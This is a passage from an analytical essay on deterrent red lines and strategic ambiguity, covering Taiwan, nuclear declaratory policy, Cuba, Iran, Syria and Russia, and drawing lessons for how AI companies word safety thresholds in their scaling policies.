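The example also assumes that the defender is certain to punish a crossing. If the challenger thinks there is only a 40 percent chance of punishment, the expected penalty falls from 20 to 8. The uncertain line that held the challenger at 0 then no longer restrains it at all, whereas a known line would still stop it just below 5. A defender who is vague about where the line is can easily create doubt by accident about whether it will punish a crossing.

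A challenger that can advance gradually does better than one that must move all at once. Suppose the penalty L is 15, which is enough to deter a single move. The challenger could still advance gradually to 2.5 and stop there if it hasn't crossed the line. If it does cross the line on the way, it pays the penalty once and then takes everything up to 10. This plan has an expected payoff of about 0.6, so it is worth trying, and only a penalty of 20 or more would rule out gradual advances altogether. An uncertain line therefore slows salami tactics but may not stop them. *Averting acute escalation in Russia's war against Ukraine* (Allison, 2025) describes a similar pattern. Russian nuclear threats had some success in holding back western military aid, but western governments kept increasing it in small steps.

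### The dispute over Taiwan

China claims Taiwan and may one day try to take it by force. American law provides for arms sales to the island, but the United States has never promised unconditionally to fight for it. In *American Support for Taiwan Must Be Unambiguous* (Foreign Affairs, 2020), Richard Haass and David Sacks of the Council on Foreign Relations (not the White House adviser David Sacks) argued that the United States should say it would respond to any Chinese use of force against Taiwan. They accepted that ambiguity had worked for four decades, because China couldn't be sure that the United States would stand aside and Taiwan's leaders couldn't be sure enough of American support to declare independence. But China had become stronger and more assertive, and Haass and Sacks thought doubt alone was unlikely to deter it any longer. In terms of the worked example, the penalty had shrunk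 relative to the prize, and a known line deters better than an uncertain one when the penalty is moderate.

Two other articles add to the case for clarity. Washington Examiner's *Games Countries Play* describes a three-round game in which the United States announces its commitment, China decides whether to attack, and the United States decides whether to fight. A government that will fight in the third round would be foolish to sound half-hearted in the first, because it would invite the attack. The game leaves out Taiwan, so it can't show how a firm promise would affect the island's behaviour. Just Security's *Strategic Ambiguity Isn't Working to Deter China on Taiwan* argues that if other US allies are unsure what Washington will do, each may wait for someone else to take on the burden of defending the island, and China can foresee this.

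Critics answered Haass and Sacks on several grounds. The American Conservative's *'Strategic Clarity' on Taiwan Is Clearly Mad* (2020) objected that the United States would take on a major commitment it didn't need. The Diplomat's *'Strategic Clarity' Won't Solve the United States' Taiwan Dilemma* (2020) argued that an explicit promise would mean little unless the United States was certain it could keep it. Chang-Liao and Fang are more concerned with coercion short of war, which strategists call the grey zone, and they think ambiguity makes the United States and its allies more resilient to it. A promise about invasion leaves China with little doubt about what it can do short of invading.

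The Strategist's *The false dichotomy between strategic clarity and dual deterrence on Taiwan* observes that both camps also tend to assume, perhaps mistakenly, that only ambiguity can restrain China and Taiwan at once. Benson's 139 conditional alliances suggest that the United States could instead promise to help Taiwan against an unprovoked attack and to stay out if Taiwan declared independence. Belfer Center's *Debating U.S. Commitments to Taiwan* concludes that a clear policy would have to define its triggers, particularly for blockades and grey-zone pressure, and specify the response. It would also have to limit moral hazard by tying stronger assurances to reforms of Taiwan's defences.

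*Strategic Ambiguity or Commitment* formally models US policy toward Taiwan and gives a reason why the best choice between ambiguity and a firm promise might change over time. Ambiguity here means that people don't even know the odds, a sense associated with Daniel Ellsberg. Each side then plans for its own worst case, so China acts as if the United States would fight, and Taiwan acts as if the Americans would not. In the model, this deters better than a promise or a refusal, but only a power sufficiently stronger than its rival can use it. Once China catches up, it can offer Taiwan guarantees of its own, so the United States has to give a firm promise to keep the island from changing sides.

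By December 2026 the United States had still not adopted the clear promise that Haass and Sacks wanted. Hass and Blanchette (2026) report that most participants in a Brookings Institution workshop wanted to adjust the American posture but keep insisting on a peaceful settlement acceptable to people on both sides. Some wanted to retrench because they thought America's capacity to deter China was eroding. In August, War Room (2026), the journal of the US Army War College, revisited Schelling's idea that carefully managed uncertainty might produce stability. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping held another summit in September, and Chew (2026) reported that they had not discussed Taiwan in detail. The American ambassador to China said that Trump had not changed Taiwan policy, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Taipei official*.

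Yet few observers thought the ambiguity was well managed. In the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Losing the Ambiguity, Missing the Strategy* (2026), Jacques deLisle described an "unstrategic ambiguity" after an earlier summit in May and a series of visits by Taiwanese politicians. In October, Brookings' *Repairing America's signaling on Taiwan* called for a consistent posture. A government that steadily refuses to answer a question leaves its opponent in doubt, but if it gives incompatible answers, the opponent may believe the most convenient one.

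Nobody can show from the historical record that ambiguity kept the peace. Benson acknowledges that the long peace between China and Taiwan may have had nothing to do with the American commitment.

### Calculated ambiguity and the commitment trap

The United States has also been deliberately vague about whether it would answer a chemical or biological attack with nuclear weapons. American officials call this policy calculated ambiguity, and many of them believed it had worked against Iraq in the 1991 Gulf War. In *Why the United States Should Not Use Nuclear Threats*, the political scientist Scott Sagan (2000) found the evidence from the war inconclusive and rejected the policy.

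On 9 January 1991, President George Bush warned Saddam Hussein that Americans would "demand the strongest possible response" if Iraq used chemical or biological weapons, supported terrorism against the coalition or destroyed Kuwait's oil fields. Bush had privately decided not to use nuclear weapons even after a chemical or biological attack, but he publicly left the possibility open. Iraq did not use chemical or biological weapons in the war, and Iraqi officials later gave the American nuclear threat as the reason.

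Sagan had reasons to doubt them. Saddam could win sympathy abroad by presenting himself as a victim of nuclear threats. At home, he could more easily tell his commanders that he had spared Iraq a nuclear attack than admit he had feared for his own position. The Americans had also told Iraq clearly that they would remove the regime if it used these weapons, so the clear threat may have had the effect that people credited to the vague one. And Iraq did take the other two actions on Bush's list, ordering terrorist attacks and setting fire to the oil fields.

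Sagan's main objection concerned what would happen if a nuclear threat failed to deter an attack. Even without a threat, an opponent can judge many of the things that affect the likelihood of retaliation, such as the interests at stake and the military risks. A public threat increases the damage to the president's reputation if he then does nothing. It deters better only because it makes him more likely to retaliate, even when he would otherwise prefer not to, a problem known as the commitment trap. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a nuclear threat cuts the chance of a biological attack from 10 percent to 6 percent but raises the chance of a nuclear reply to such an attack from 5 percent to 40 percent. The overall chance of nuclear retaliation then rises from 0.5 percent to 2.4 percent.

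Sagan thought ambiguity would often fail to leave room to escape the trap. In September 1962, President Kennedy gave only vague warnings about Soviet missiles in Cuba, but when he learned the missiles were there, he felt his words had committed him to act. Officials also struggle to stay vague. In 1998, the general in charge of America's nuclear forces told reporters that nuclear weapons "will be used" in response to rogue states' use of weapons of mass destruction. Two years earlier, a Pentagon official had named the nuclear bomb that could destroy a suspected Libyan chemical weapons plant. The resulting protests led the Pentagon to deny that it was considering using nuclear weapons against the plant.

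Vagueness is also dangerous because it frightens opponents. Leaders who fear that a sudden nuclear strike could kill them may let officers in the field launch chemical or biological weapons without further orders. Saddam told visiting American senators in 1990 that he had given such instructions in case an atomic bomb hit Iraq. During the war, the Americans blew up an ammunition bunker near Basra, and the explosion was so large that the Soviets and the Israelis asked Washington whether it had been nuclear. An Iraqi officer with those instructions might have assumed it was and launched his weapons without checking.

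In a reply quoted by the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, the French strategist Bruno Tertrais asked why there should be a trap if nobody had promised a nuclear response. He could not believe that a president would order one for the sake of reputation. Sagan argued in *Correspondence* that threats can create the problem whether leaders state them "ambiguously or clearly". Tertrais is surely right that vague words make it easier to back down, but Kennedy's reaction shows that a leader may still not feel free to do so. Modern War Institute's *The Corcyra Dilemma* adds that a challenge can make a commitment more valuable to the state that gave it, leaving that state less free than it expected.

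Sagan wanted the United States to promise, clearly and often, a devastating response with conventional weapons. Leaders would be willing to carry out that threat, and officials could repeat it without causing a crisis. Sagan admitted that it would deter some attackers less. In a later essay, he proposed replacing calculated ambiguity over biological and cyber attacks with "deterrence by denial", which means persuading attackers that they would fail. Mazzone (2024), in *The Illogic of US Nuclear Declaratory Policy in Today's Strategic Environment*, also thinks the policy has outlived its purpose, because it suited a contest with a single rival and the United States now faces both Russia and China.

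### Doubt as a substitute for weapons

By the late 1990s Saddam no longer had weapons of mass destruction, but he refused to remove all doubt because he thought that doing so would encourage his enemies to attack. *Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2008) models this kind of situation. A big power must decide whether to attack a small one, which can secretly try to acquire advanced weapons and can admit or refuse inspectors. The big power's leader may be a dove who never wants to attack, a hawk who always does, or an opportunist who will attack only if the small power is probably unarmed.

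If inspectors reveal everything, the small power has a strong reason to arm, because an opportunist will attack it if it doesn't. If the small power can hide whether it is armed, the opportunist may hold back for fear that it is, so the small power has less need to pay for weapons. Ambiguity can therefore reduce the spread of weapons and leave even the big power better off, contrary to the usual view that inspections promote peace.

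The result depends on what the weapons cost, adjusted for the chance that the programme fails and for how useful the weapons would be in a war. If they cost too much, the small power would not arm even under inspection, and the big power gains nothing by tolerating secrecy. If they are cheap, the small power will probably arm anyway. Ambiguity helps every type of big-power leader only when the cost is between these extremes. Even then, an opportunist may attack a country that turns out to have the weapons, which Baliga and Sjöström call a costly mistake.

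Their model is about doubt over what a country possesses, so its closest parallel in AI is misusers' doubt over how well a company monitors them. Doubt discourages a small power from buying weapons because it already provides some of the protection they would bring. Similarly, a company that can deter misusers with secrecy has less reason to pay for safeguards that work. This effect may be good for the world when it reduces weapons, but it is a problem for safety policy when it weakens safeguards.

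### When a company threatens only itself

In the worked example, the challenger held back because someone else had placed the line. Suppose the challenger is an AI company, x measures how far it pushes into dangerous capabilities, and L is its loss from the halt it has promised. If its policy is vague, it can always advance first and then say that the line is a little further on. Its payoff is then x instead of x − Lx/10, so it goes to 10 however large L is, whereas a penalty of 20 kept an outsider at 0.

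A state values ambiguity partly because it remains free to stay out of a war. The same freedom lets a company continue with a model that its policy was meant to stop, and ambiguity gives the company little reason for caution. Its leaders need not be dishonest to do this, since they may sincerely believe a generous reading of the policy.

A vague threshold can deter the company if someone else will later decide what it meant. A court or regulator whose judgement the company can't predict would restore the uncertainty, much as Benson's outside body does. The penalty would still have to be large, and California's fines alone are too small to have much effect, whether or not the company knows where the line is.

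One argument for open wording, even without an outside judge, is that the people who build a company's products don't decide where the line is. If a blocked launch would waste a year of their work, they may add safeguards early to be sure of approval. The example suggests that this works only when a refusal would hurt them badly, since they may be willing to risk a moderate loss. Open wording, like an exact rule, also fails if the teams expect a waiver.

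Vague thresholds make it harder for a rival to plan to overtake a company at the moment it pauses. But they also discourage rivals that would pause if others did. Like the allies who wait for one another over Taiwan, each company may hold back from committing itself because it can't tell what the others will do. Anthropic's hope for a "race to the top" depended on rivals following its example, and a clear promise is easier to follow than a vague one.

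The case for ambiguity is stronger when it is aimed at would-be misusers. Sagan pointed out that an attacker may keep an attack just small enough to avoid the threatened response. Similarly, if a company published the exact number of suspicious requests that would lead to a ban, misusers would know how many they could safely make. The company can keep that number secret and still state exactly which capability would make it halt a launch. These two positions do not contradict each other, unlike Eisenhower's messages to the two sides in China. The company could also show the number to an outside assessor, so that what it hides from misusers would still be scrutinized.

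A rigid rule could still force a harmful halt, either through a false alarm or because the pause hands the lead to a more reckless developer. Vague wording lets the company avoid such a halt, but executives can lose that flexibility as easily as American officials did if they describe the policy in stronger terms than it contains. Sagan recommended making a clear promise that one would be willing to keep. A company unwilling to stop all research might instead promise exactly when it would withhold a model from customers. That promise would be easier to keep, but it would not address the risks from a model that was already dangerous inside the company or that thieves could steal.

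## Red lines between states that were tested

Arguments about clear and ambiguous threats depend on guesses about how an opponent will react. Historians can check those guesses against a few crises in which one government publicly drew a line and another crossed it or stopped just short, because some of the private papers are now open. The exact wording mattered in these crises, but often less than where the line lay and how much the government that drew it was willing to sacrifice to enforce it.

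### Kennedy and the missiles in Cuba

In the summer of 1962, the Soviet Union was shipping arms to Cuba, and domestic critics called President John F. Kennedy's policy timid. His *Statement on Cuba* of 4 September (Kennedy, 1962) listed things the United States had not found on the island, including an organised combat force from any Soviet bloc country, military bases provided to Russia, and "offensive ground-to-ground missiles". He added, "Were it to be otherwise, the gravest issues would arise."

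Nine days later, in *The President's News Conference* (Kennedy, 1962), he said that if Cuba became "an offensive military base of significant capacity for the Soviet Union", the United States would do "whatever must be done" to protect itself. Reporters asked when a defensive build-up would become offensive, and Kennedy pointed to the missiles and bases he had already named. When a reporter pressed him for a rule, he said the government would make "appropriate military judgments" after consulting the Joint Chiefs of Staff. His threshold was therefore clear for missiles but vague for almost everything else, and he did not specify how the United States would respond.

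Moscow answered on 11 September that its weapons in Cuba were "designed exclusively for defensive purposes". Kennedy (1962) later quoted this assurance in *JFK speech Oct 22 1962* and called it false. Khrushchev had decided to send the missiles months earlier, and the first ones reached Cuba within days of Kennedy's September statements. The warning came too late to affect that decision. Khrushchev could still have recalled the ships, but he added short-range nuclear weapons to the shipment instead.

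Kennedy had not expected anyone to test his line. According to the JFK Library (2007), he had accepted, perhaps too readily, the experts' judgement that putting missiles in Cuba would be inconsistent with Soviet policy. On 16 October, after a spy plane had photographed the missile sites, he told his advisers that he should have said in September that the United States didn't care.

Kennedy then benefited from having left his response open. He had days to choose between an air strike and a naval blockade, and he chose the blockade. George, Hall and Simons, in *The Limits of Coercive Diplomacy*, quote his later remark about what would have happened if he had been forced to act in the first twenty-four hours: "I don't think we would have chosen as prudently". The historian David Krugler, in his introduction to the *Statement on Cuba*, writes that the generals who wanted an air strike did not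 know the Soviet commander had authority to use the island's nuclear weapons in its defence. If Kennedy had promised in September to bomb any missile site, he would have found it much harder to choose the safer course.

The Soviet Union withdrew its missiles from Cuba in return for an American promise not to invade the island and a secret one to remove American missiles from Turkey. On 20 November Kennedy announced that the Soviet Union would also remove its bombers, and he lifted the blockade.

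Dan Altman, a political scientist, used the crisis as a case study in his dissertation, *Red lines and faits accomplis in interstate coercion and crisis* (Altman, 2015). In later work using declassified papers, he counted eleven red lines in the crisis and used them to question two popular lessons. One is that a government loses its credibility if it fails to punish a violation. Kennedy's September list had included an organised Soviet combat force, and about 41,000 Soviet military personnel turned out to be in Cuba. The United States never forced them out, and the following winter Kennedy still described Soviet equipment and technicians there as a serious concern. American credibility suffered no obvious harm, though Altman allows that the story of a complete American victory may have helped protect it.

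Altman argues that a violation opens a brief "window of credibility", in which the violator fears punishment and the other side can offer restraint in return for a concession. On 27 October 1962, a Soviet missile shot down an American spy plane over Cuba. American officials had planned to bomb the missile battery if this happened, but Kennedy held back. That evening, his brother Robert warned the Soviet ambassador that the United States would fire back if it happened again, and offered to remove American missiles from Turkey. Khrushchev gave way the next day. Historians still disagree about why. His son's account gives more weight to the downing of the plane than Khrushchev's own memoirs do.

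Altman also questions the lesson that every part of a red line must be unambiguous. He finds that leaders often do best when they make a clear demand but leave the consequence unclear, as Kennedy did over the missiles in Cuba. This ambiguity works because the opponent has to imagine the consequence, whereas a company that sets its own threshold can choose the consequence itself.

*The Cuban Missile Crisis at 60* (Morgan, 2023) reports that early accounts described the outcome as an American victory, while recent historians see a "dangerous draw". The secret bargain helps explain the difference, because for years people who cited Cuba as proof that firmness works did not know how much Kennedy had conceded. Kennedy's speechwriter Theodore Sorensen said the bargain was kept secret because allies had to trust that "we would not back down" (Harvard Gazette, 2007).

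### Small steps and sudden grabs

An opponent can defeat a red line without openly defying it. It can use salami tactics, advancing a little at a time, or a fait accompli, taking something limited all at once and leaving the other side to decide whether getting it back is worth a fight.

Altman (2018), in *Is the Fait Accompli the Primary Challenge for Deterrence*, distinguishes a fait accompli from brute force and coercion with the example of an armed robber who meets a rich man holding his wallet. The robber can shoot the man and take the wallet, which is brute force. He can demand it at gunpoint, which is coercion. Or he can grab it and bet that the man won't attack him to recover it, which is a fait accompli. A fait accompli needs no credible threat beforehand, only a prize small enough that the victim would rather lose it than fight. Russia's seizure of Crimea in 2014 was a fait accompli.

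States seize territory more often than they obtain it through threats. The National Interest's *Wanna Conquer Some Territory?* reports that Altman counted 112 land grabs between 1918 and 2016, but only 13 cases in which a public threat persuaded a state to give up territory. Dartmouth's Dickey Center describes his later data on 175 attempted conquests up to 2024, which show that since 1945 states have increasingly seized small areas and then tried to avoid war. Altman also counted 36 seizures of islands since 1918, of which only Argentina's seizure of the Falklands led to war.

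Repeated slicing is much rarer, at least with land in peacetime. Altman and Nicholas Miller found only a handful of cases since 1918, such as Germany's expansion in the 1930s. One reason may be that the victim notices the pattern after a slice or two and starts to treat each new slice as part of it.

Stating a red line clearly doesn't solve either problem. Altman calls a clear declaratory policy "no panacea" and prefers tripwires, such as the American troops in West Berlin, whom an invader would have had to fight. But stationing troops is itself a provocation, and a weak ally's troops may not be enough to deter an attack.

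Thresholds for AI models are vulnerable to both tactics. If a company compares each model only with the previous one, ten models that each raise a risk by 8 percent will more than double it, even though no single step looks significant. Anthropic's 2023 policy avoided this by comparing models with search engines and textbooks. A company that releases a model first and publishes its safety tests later presents everyone else with a fait accompli, because withdrawing a product that customers already use is harder than delaying it.

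### Four ways a line can be weak

In his dissertation, Altman traced successful grabs to weaknesses in the line itself. He found that two-thirds of land grabs since 1918 targeted a grey area, meaning either an island awkwardly placed between two countries or a stretch of disputed border. He and Miller then applied the idea to red lines against nuclear weapons programmes. They identified four weaknesses:

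- An *arbitrary* line has no natural break to mark it, so a small step across looks trivial. Enriching uranium to 6 percent doesn't feel very different from enriching it to 5.
- An *imprecise* line leaves doubt about what counts. Israel promised the United States not to "introduce" nuclear weapons into the Middle East, and in 1968 its ambassador, Yitzhak Rabin, suggested that an untested and unannounced weapon would not count.
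- An *unverifiable* line covers something that outsiders can't observe, or can't prove afterwards.
- An *incomplete* line blocks one route to the forbidden result and leaves another open.

Of the four weaknesses, only imprecision is a fault in the wording. A precise line can still have the other three, and a numerical limit is especially likely to be arbitrary. *Red Lines and Green Lights* (Lebovic, 2016) examines several possible nuclear lines and finds drawbacks in each. The table shows typical gaps.

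| Red line | What it leaves open |
|---|---|
| No nuclear test | The state can enrich and hide material for several bombs before it tests one. |
| No finished weapon | Work on a weapon can take place in small workshops, and outsiders may not learn of it for years. |
| No more than a set amount of enriched uranium | The state can stop just below the limit and install more centrifuges. |
| No enrichment plants at all | Outsiders may miss a hidden plant, and countries that want fuel for civilian reactors will object. |

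Even a line with a clear number can fail when the government that set it has a more urgent priority. In 1984 President Reagan warned Pakistan's ruler, Zia-ul-Haq, that enriching uranium above 5 percent would endanger American aid. Within a few years, American officials had evidence that Pakistan had gone well past that level. But the United States needed Pakistan's help against the Soviet army in Afghanistan, and it did not cut off the aid until 1990, after that army had left. An AI company faces a similar conflict when a model crosses an exact threshold shortly before a valuable launch.

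### Netanyahu's line on enrichment

Less than 1 percent of natural uranium is the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Centrifuges raise that share to about 4 percent for most reactors and about 90 percent for weapons. By 2012, Iran was also enriching some uranium to 20 percent. That September, Israeli prime minister Benjamin Netanyahu held up a cartoon of a bomb at the United Nations and drew a red line near the top. He said Iran had to stop before it completed "the second stage of nuclear enrichment necessary to make a bomb". Lebovic interprets this as limiting Iran's stock of 20 percent uranium to the amount needed for one weapon. Netanyahu did not say what the response would be, but listeners understood that he meant an attack.

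Iran reportedly stayed below the limit by turning part of its 20 percent uranium into material for reactor fuel, which kept the remaining stock under the roughly 240 kilograms that analysts thought a bomb would require. Meanwhile, it kept installing centrifuges. Lebovic notes that Iran went from a couple of hundred to almost 20,000 in the twelve years before an interim agreement in late 2013, and that the extra capacity was as dangerous as a larger stock of 20 percent uranium.

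Some rounded arithmetic shows why. Suppose making enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb takes 5,000 units of enrichment work, and each centrifuge does one unit a year. A sufficient stock of ordinary reactor fuel leaves 1,500 units to do, and a sufficient stock of 20 percent uranium leaves only 500. The time to a bomb's worth of material, in days, is then:

365 × (work remaining) / (number of centrifuges)

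| Starting stock | 10,000 centrifuges | 30,000 centrifuges |
|---|---|---|
| Reactor fuel only | 55 days | 18 days |
| A bomb's worth of 20 percent uranium | 18 days | 6 days |

Netanyahu's 2012 red line was precise and fairly easy for inspectors to check, but it was incomplete because it limited Iran's stockpile of medium-enriched uranium and not its number of centrifuges. Iran could have obeyed it, tripled its centrifuges, and been as close to a bomb as if it had broken the rule with the original number.

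It is uncertain whether the red line deterred Iran. Iran may have held back because it feared an Israeli attack, wanted relief from sanctions, or had no plan to build a bomb soon. Lebovic adds that the other side may read an explicit line as permission to "snuggle up to the line".

President Obama drew a different red line, at an Iranian nuclear weapon rather than the capability to make one. Hymans and Gratias trace the disagreement to whether a bomb's worth of highly enriched uranium is practically the same as a bomb. Lebovic thinks such technical arguments hide a deeper disagreement about Iran's intentions. Nobody draws red lines for Japan, although its nuclear industry is more advanced than Iran's.

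Later American administrations tried other wordings. Brewer and Nephew's *The new red line on Iran will fail* describes how the first Trump administration refused to let the time Iran would need to produce material for a bomb fall below one year. That line covered uranium stocks and centrifuges together, but anyone applying it had to rely on estimates. Iran crossed it anyway, and in early 2023 a Pentagon official estimated the time at about twelve days.

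The Biden administration went back to vaguer language. Brewer and Miller's *A Redline for Iran?* quotes an American envoy who said the United States would not "sit idly by" if Iran's advances got "too close for comfort". JINSA's *Blocking the Breakout* argued for a line that was "firm but not overly precise", but only if it was backed by a record of military action against Iranian provocations. In June 2025, Israel and the United States bombed Iran's enrichment plants. By then Iran had more than 400 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, far beyond what Netanyahu's line had allowed.

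### Obama's line on chemical weapons

Obama set this century's best-known red line on 20 August 2012, during Syria's civil war, while answering a reporter. He said that "a red line for us" was seeing "a whole bunch of chemical weapons moving around or being utilized", and that this would "change my calculus". *Red Lines for War* (2015) presents the remark as a clear message to Bashar al-Assad, Syria's president. Lebovic points out that the remark did not specify the quantity of chemicals, the certainty required, how far the government had to be responsible, or the time and nature of the response.

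Syrian forces first used chemical weapons in small amounts. In June 2013, the White House concluded that they had used the nerve agent sarin several times, killing 100 to 150 people, and promised the rebels more support. These attacks were close to salami tactics, since a few small ones were not obviously "a whole bunch". On 21 August, a much larger sarin attack hit Ghouta, outside Damascus, killing more than 1,400 people by the American government's estimate.

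Obama prepared to bomb Syria, but the British parliament voted against joining in. He then asked Congress for approval, which he seemed unlikely to get. Russia proposed that Syria give up its chemical weapons. Within days, Assad's government, which had long avoided admitting that it had any, joined the treaty banning them. By June 2014 the last of roughly 1,300 tonnes of declared chemicals had left the country.

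Critics count Obama's red line on Syria as the classic empty threat. Defenders reply that the agreement to remove Syria's chemical weapons eliminated far more of the arsenal than air strikes could have destroyed. Obama's loose wording left him little freedom because almost everyone took it as a promise to use force, which supports Sagan's warning that vague words can trap a leader too. The agreement also fits Altman's idea of a window of credibility. For a few weeks Assad and his Russian allies expected an attack, and Obama agreed not to strike in exchange for the stockpile.

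The bargain also had gaps. Inspectors started from Syria's own declaration, which was incomplete. The treaty bans the use of chlorine as a weapon but not its possession, because industry needs it. The regime kept its chlorine and dropped barrels of it on towns. Researchers at the Global Public Policy Institute in Berlin later counted 336 chemical attacks in the war, around nine in ten of them after the Ghouta attack. Another sarin attack, on Khan Shaykhun in April 2017, killed more than 80 people. President Trump ordered a missile strike on a Syrian air base three days later.

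The threat produced a large concession on the stockpile but much less on the attacks. An AI company's response to a crossed threshold can be just as hard to judge. If a company promised to pause but instead adds strong safeguards against one kind of misuse, it has broken its promise but may still have reduced the danger.

### Korea and Kuwait

In two other cases, commentators blame the lack of a red line. Acheson's January 1950 speech left Korea outside the American defence perimeter. He said of places beyond the perimeter that "no person can guarantee these areas against military attack", and that a victim should rely first on its own resistance and then on the United Nations. North Korea invaded the South in June, and American forces were fighting there within two weeks.

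Historians doubt that the speech caused the invasion. North Korea's leader, Kim Il-sung, had been asking Stalin for permission to invade since 1949. Stalin refused until early 1950. By then American combat troops had left Korea, the Communists had won in China and the Soviet Union had tested an atomic bomb. Any of these probably mattered more to him than the speech. Acheson also could not have described the American response accurately, because President Truman decided to fight only after the attack.

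In October 1950, China's premier, Zhou Enlai, told the Indian ambassador that China would intervene if American troops crossed into North Korea. The warning was clear, but American officials distrusted the ambassador and thought China was bluffing. The troops crossed, and China entered the war.

Forty years later, Iraq massed troops on the border of Kuwait. On 25 July 1990, the American ambassador, April Glaspie, met Saddam Hussein. According to the Iraqi transcript, she told him that "we have no opinion on the Arab-Arab conflicts". Iraq invaded eight days later, and many people have called her statement a green light. Glaspie said that the Iraqis had cut her warnings from the transcript, and captured Iraqi records suggest that Saddam already believed the United States was conspiring against him. If so, he is unlikely to have waited for an American ambassador's permission. A clear warning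 might still have stopped him, but we can't tell from what he did without one.

### Russia's moving warnings

Russia has created the opposite problem by issuing too many warnings to track. When he invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022, Vladimir Putin said that anyone who interfered would face consequences "such as you have never seen in your entire history". That September, Russia's foreign ministry said that the United States would cross a red line if it gave Ukraine longer-range missiles. Western governments nevertheless sent rocket launchers, then tanks, long-range missiles and fighter aircraft. In September 2024, Putin said that letting Ukraine fire western missiles deep into Russia would mean that NATO countries were at war with Russia. The United States allowed it two months later. Russia loosened its published conditions for using nuclear weapons and fired a new type of missile at the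 Ukrainian city of Dnipro, but it did not attack NATO.

In August 2024, after Ukrainian troops had entered Russia's Kursk region without provoking a nuclear response, Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, argued that Putin was bluffing. On this reading, each delivery of Western weapons that Russia left unpunished made its next warning less frightening, and Ukrainians died while the West delayed needlessly.

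On the other reading, the warnings achieved a good deal. The United States refused for more than a year to supply long-range missiles, and no NATO government sent forces to fight. Allison's view, that the threats slowed western aid without stopping it, falls in between. The slow pace of aid also makes it hard to prove that Russia was bluffing. Western governments were using salami tactics themselves, increasing aid in small steps, and Russia's tolerance of each step doesn't show how it would have reacted to all of the aid at once in the spring of 2022.

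The simplest limits held better than the warnings about particular weapons. NATO kept its own troops out of the fighting, and for at least the first three years Russia did not bomb the depots in Poland that the arms passed through. Everyone would recognise sending soldiers into battle or bombing a NATO member as crossing a line, but a missile with a range of 300 kilometres is not obviously different from one with a range of 150. Both sides also had strong reasons to avoid a wider war, so the clarity of these limits doesn't fully explain why they held.

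Before Russia invaded Ukraine, the United States drew a red line of its own, threatening severe sanctions if Russia attacked. In *When Redlines Fail*, Altman and Powers warned that an adversary can ignore such a line, and that public threats may provoke it to resist. They opposed imposing sanctions in advance, because Putin would gain nothing by holding back unless he expected the maximum penalty for attacking and the minimum for complying. An AI company's safety threshold also needs to keep the penalty for complying to a minimum. If product teams expect a long delay whatever their tests show, they have little reason to build safeguards early.

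### The lines nobody crossed

The red lines people remember are almost all ones that somebody crossed, because when a line works there is no crisis to write about. Suppose, hypothetically, that governments draw 100 red lines. In 50 cases the opponent doesn't want to cross. In the other 50 it does, but 30 opponents hold back for fear of the response and 20 cross. The government then backs down in 15 of those 20 cases.

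Suppose states draw 100 red lines, each for a different opponent. Fifty opponents are tempted to cross, 20 do, and the threat is carried out against only five of them. A historian who studies only the crossings will find that no line deterred anyone and that three-quarters of the threats were empty. A government that counts every line will claim that 80 percent of them worked. The fairest figure is 60 percent, because 30 of the 50 tempted opponents held back. But calculating it requires knowing which of the 80 opponents who did not cross were tempted, and they have every reason to deny it.

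The crossings are also an unrepresentative sample. Opponents prefer to test the lines they expect nobody to enforce, so 15 out of 20 probably overstates how often governments would back down if someone tested every line. Miller similarly argues that American sanctions against nuclear proliferation look less effective than they are. Countries that depend on the United States are often deterred by the threat alone and never start a weapons programme, so the United States mostly imposes sanctions on states that can bear them.

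The same caution applies to Altman's finding that two-thirds of land grabs targeted a grey area. We can judge the danger from that share only if we also know how many grey areas there were to seize and how much states wanted them.

Companies' records of keeping to their thresholds can mislead in the same way. A company that adds safeguards early because it fears a pause will never have a dramatic example of keeping its promise, while another may boast of a perfect record when its models have never come near the threshold.

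### What backing down does to a reputation

Kennedy and his advisers believed that a retreat in one place would invite challenges everywhere. Several political scientists have looked for evidence of this and found less than they expected. In *Reputation and International Politics* (1996), Jonathan Mercer argued that when an opponent backs down, leaders tend to attribute the retreat to circumstances rather than weak character, so they don't assume the opponent will back down again. In *Calculating Credibility* (2005), Daryl Press examined Germany's decisions in the 1930s and the crises over Berlin and Cuba, and found that leaders judged a threat mainly by the other side's military power and the interests at stake. They paid little attention to whether the other side had kept its word before.

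Reputation appears to matter more in statistical work. Alex Weisiger and Keren Yarhi-Milo found in 2015 that countries that had backed down in earlier disputes were more likely to face new challenges. This may be compatible with Press's result, because he studied what leaders thought once a crisis had begun, and a reputation for firmness may have most of its effect earlier, by preventing crises. Other researchers have found that part of a reputation belongs to the leader rather than the country, so a successor may not inherit all of it.

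It is hard to settle whether a weak response in a particular case encouraged a later challenge. Morgan reports Frederick Kempe's view that Kennedy's failure to resist the Berlin Wall in 1961 encouraged Khrushchev to misbehave in Cuba. Morgan calls this criticism overdone, because Kennedy had no better option in Berlin that didn't risk nuclear war, but he also says Khrushchev left their meeting in Vienna still half believing that Kennedy might flinch. Senator John McCain blamed Russia's seizure of Crimea in 2014 on Obama's "feckless" foreign policy, of which the Syrian red line was the most famous example. But Russia's naval base in Crimea and its fear of losing influence in Ukraine gave it strong reasons to act whatever Obama had done in Syria.

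Reputation probably matters more for an AI company than it does between states. Berlin and Cuba differed in geography, military balance and what each side stood to lose, so Khrushchev could learn only a little about one from the other. A company faces nearly the same choice with every new model, usually under the same leaders and with the same kind of reward at stake, so staff who have seen it waive a threshold once have good reason to expect it to do so again.

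## How AI companies word their triggers and responses

Staff can hold a company to its safety policy only as far as the wording allows, and companies revise that wording. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 on 8 July 2026, the fifth version in less than five months. Anthropic still listed that version as current on 2 December. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) dates from April 2025, and the company was still applying its thresholds in September 2026. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published frameworks in 2025 that are useful for comparison.

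### Close definitions and limited promises at Anthropic

Anthropic's most carefully defined trigger concerns new kinds of chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches it if a well-resourced team could use the model in place of one of the few world-leading specialists the project would otherwise need. Footnotes explain almost every term. A well-resourced team might have millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top universities, and the specialists number in the hundreds. The comparison is with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023, and the weapon must be able to do at least as much harm as COVID-19. With these definitions, two experts would understand the trigger the same way, even if they disagreed about whether a model reaches it.

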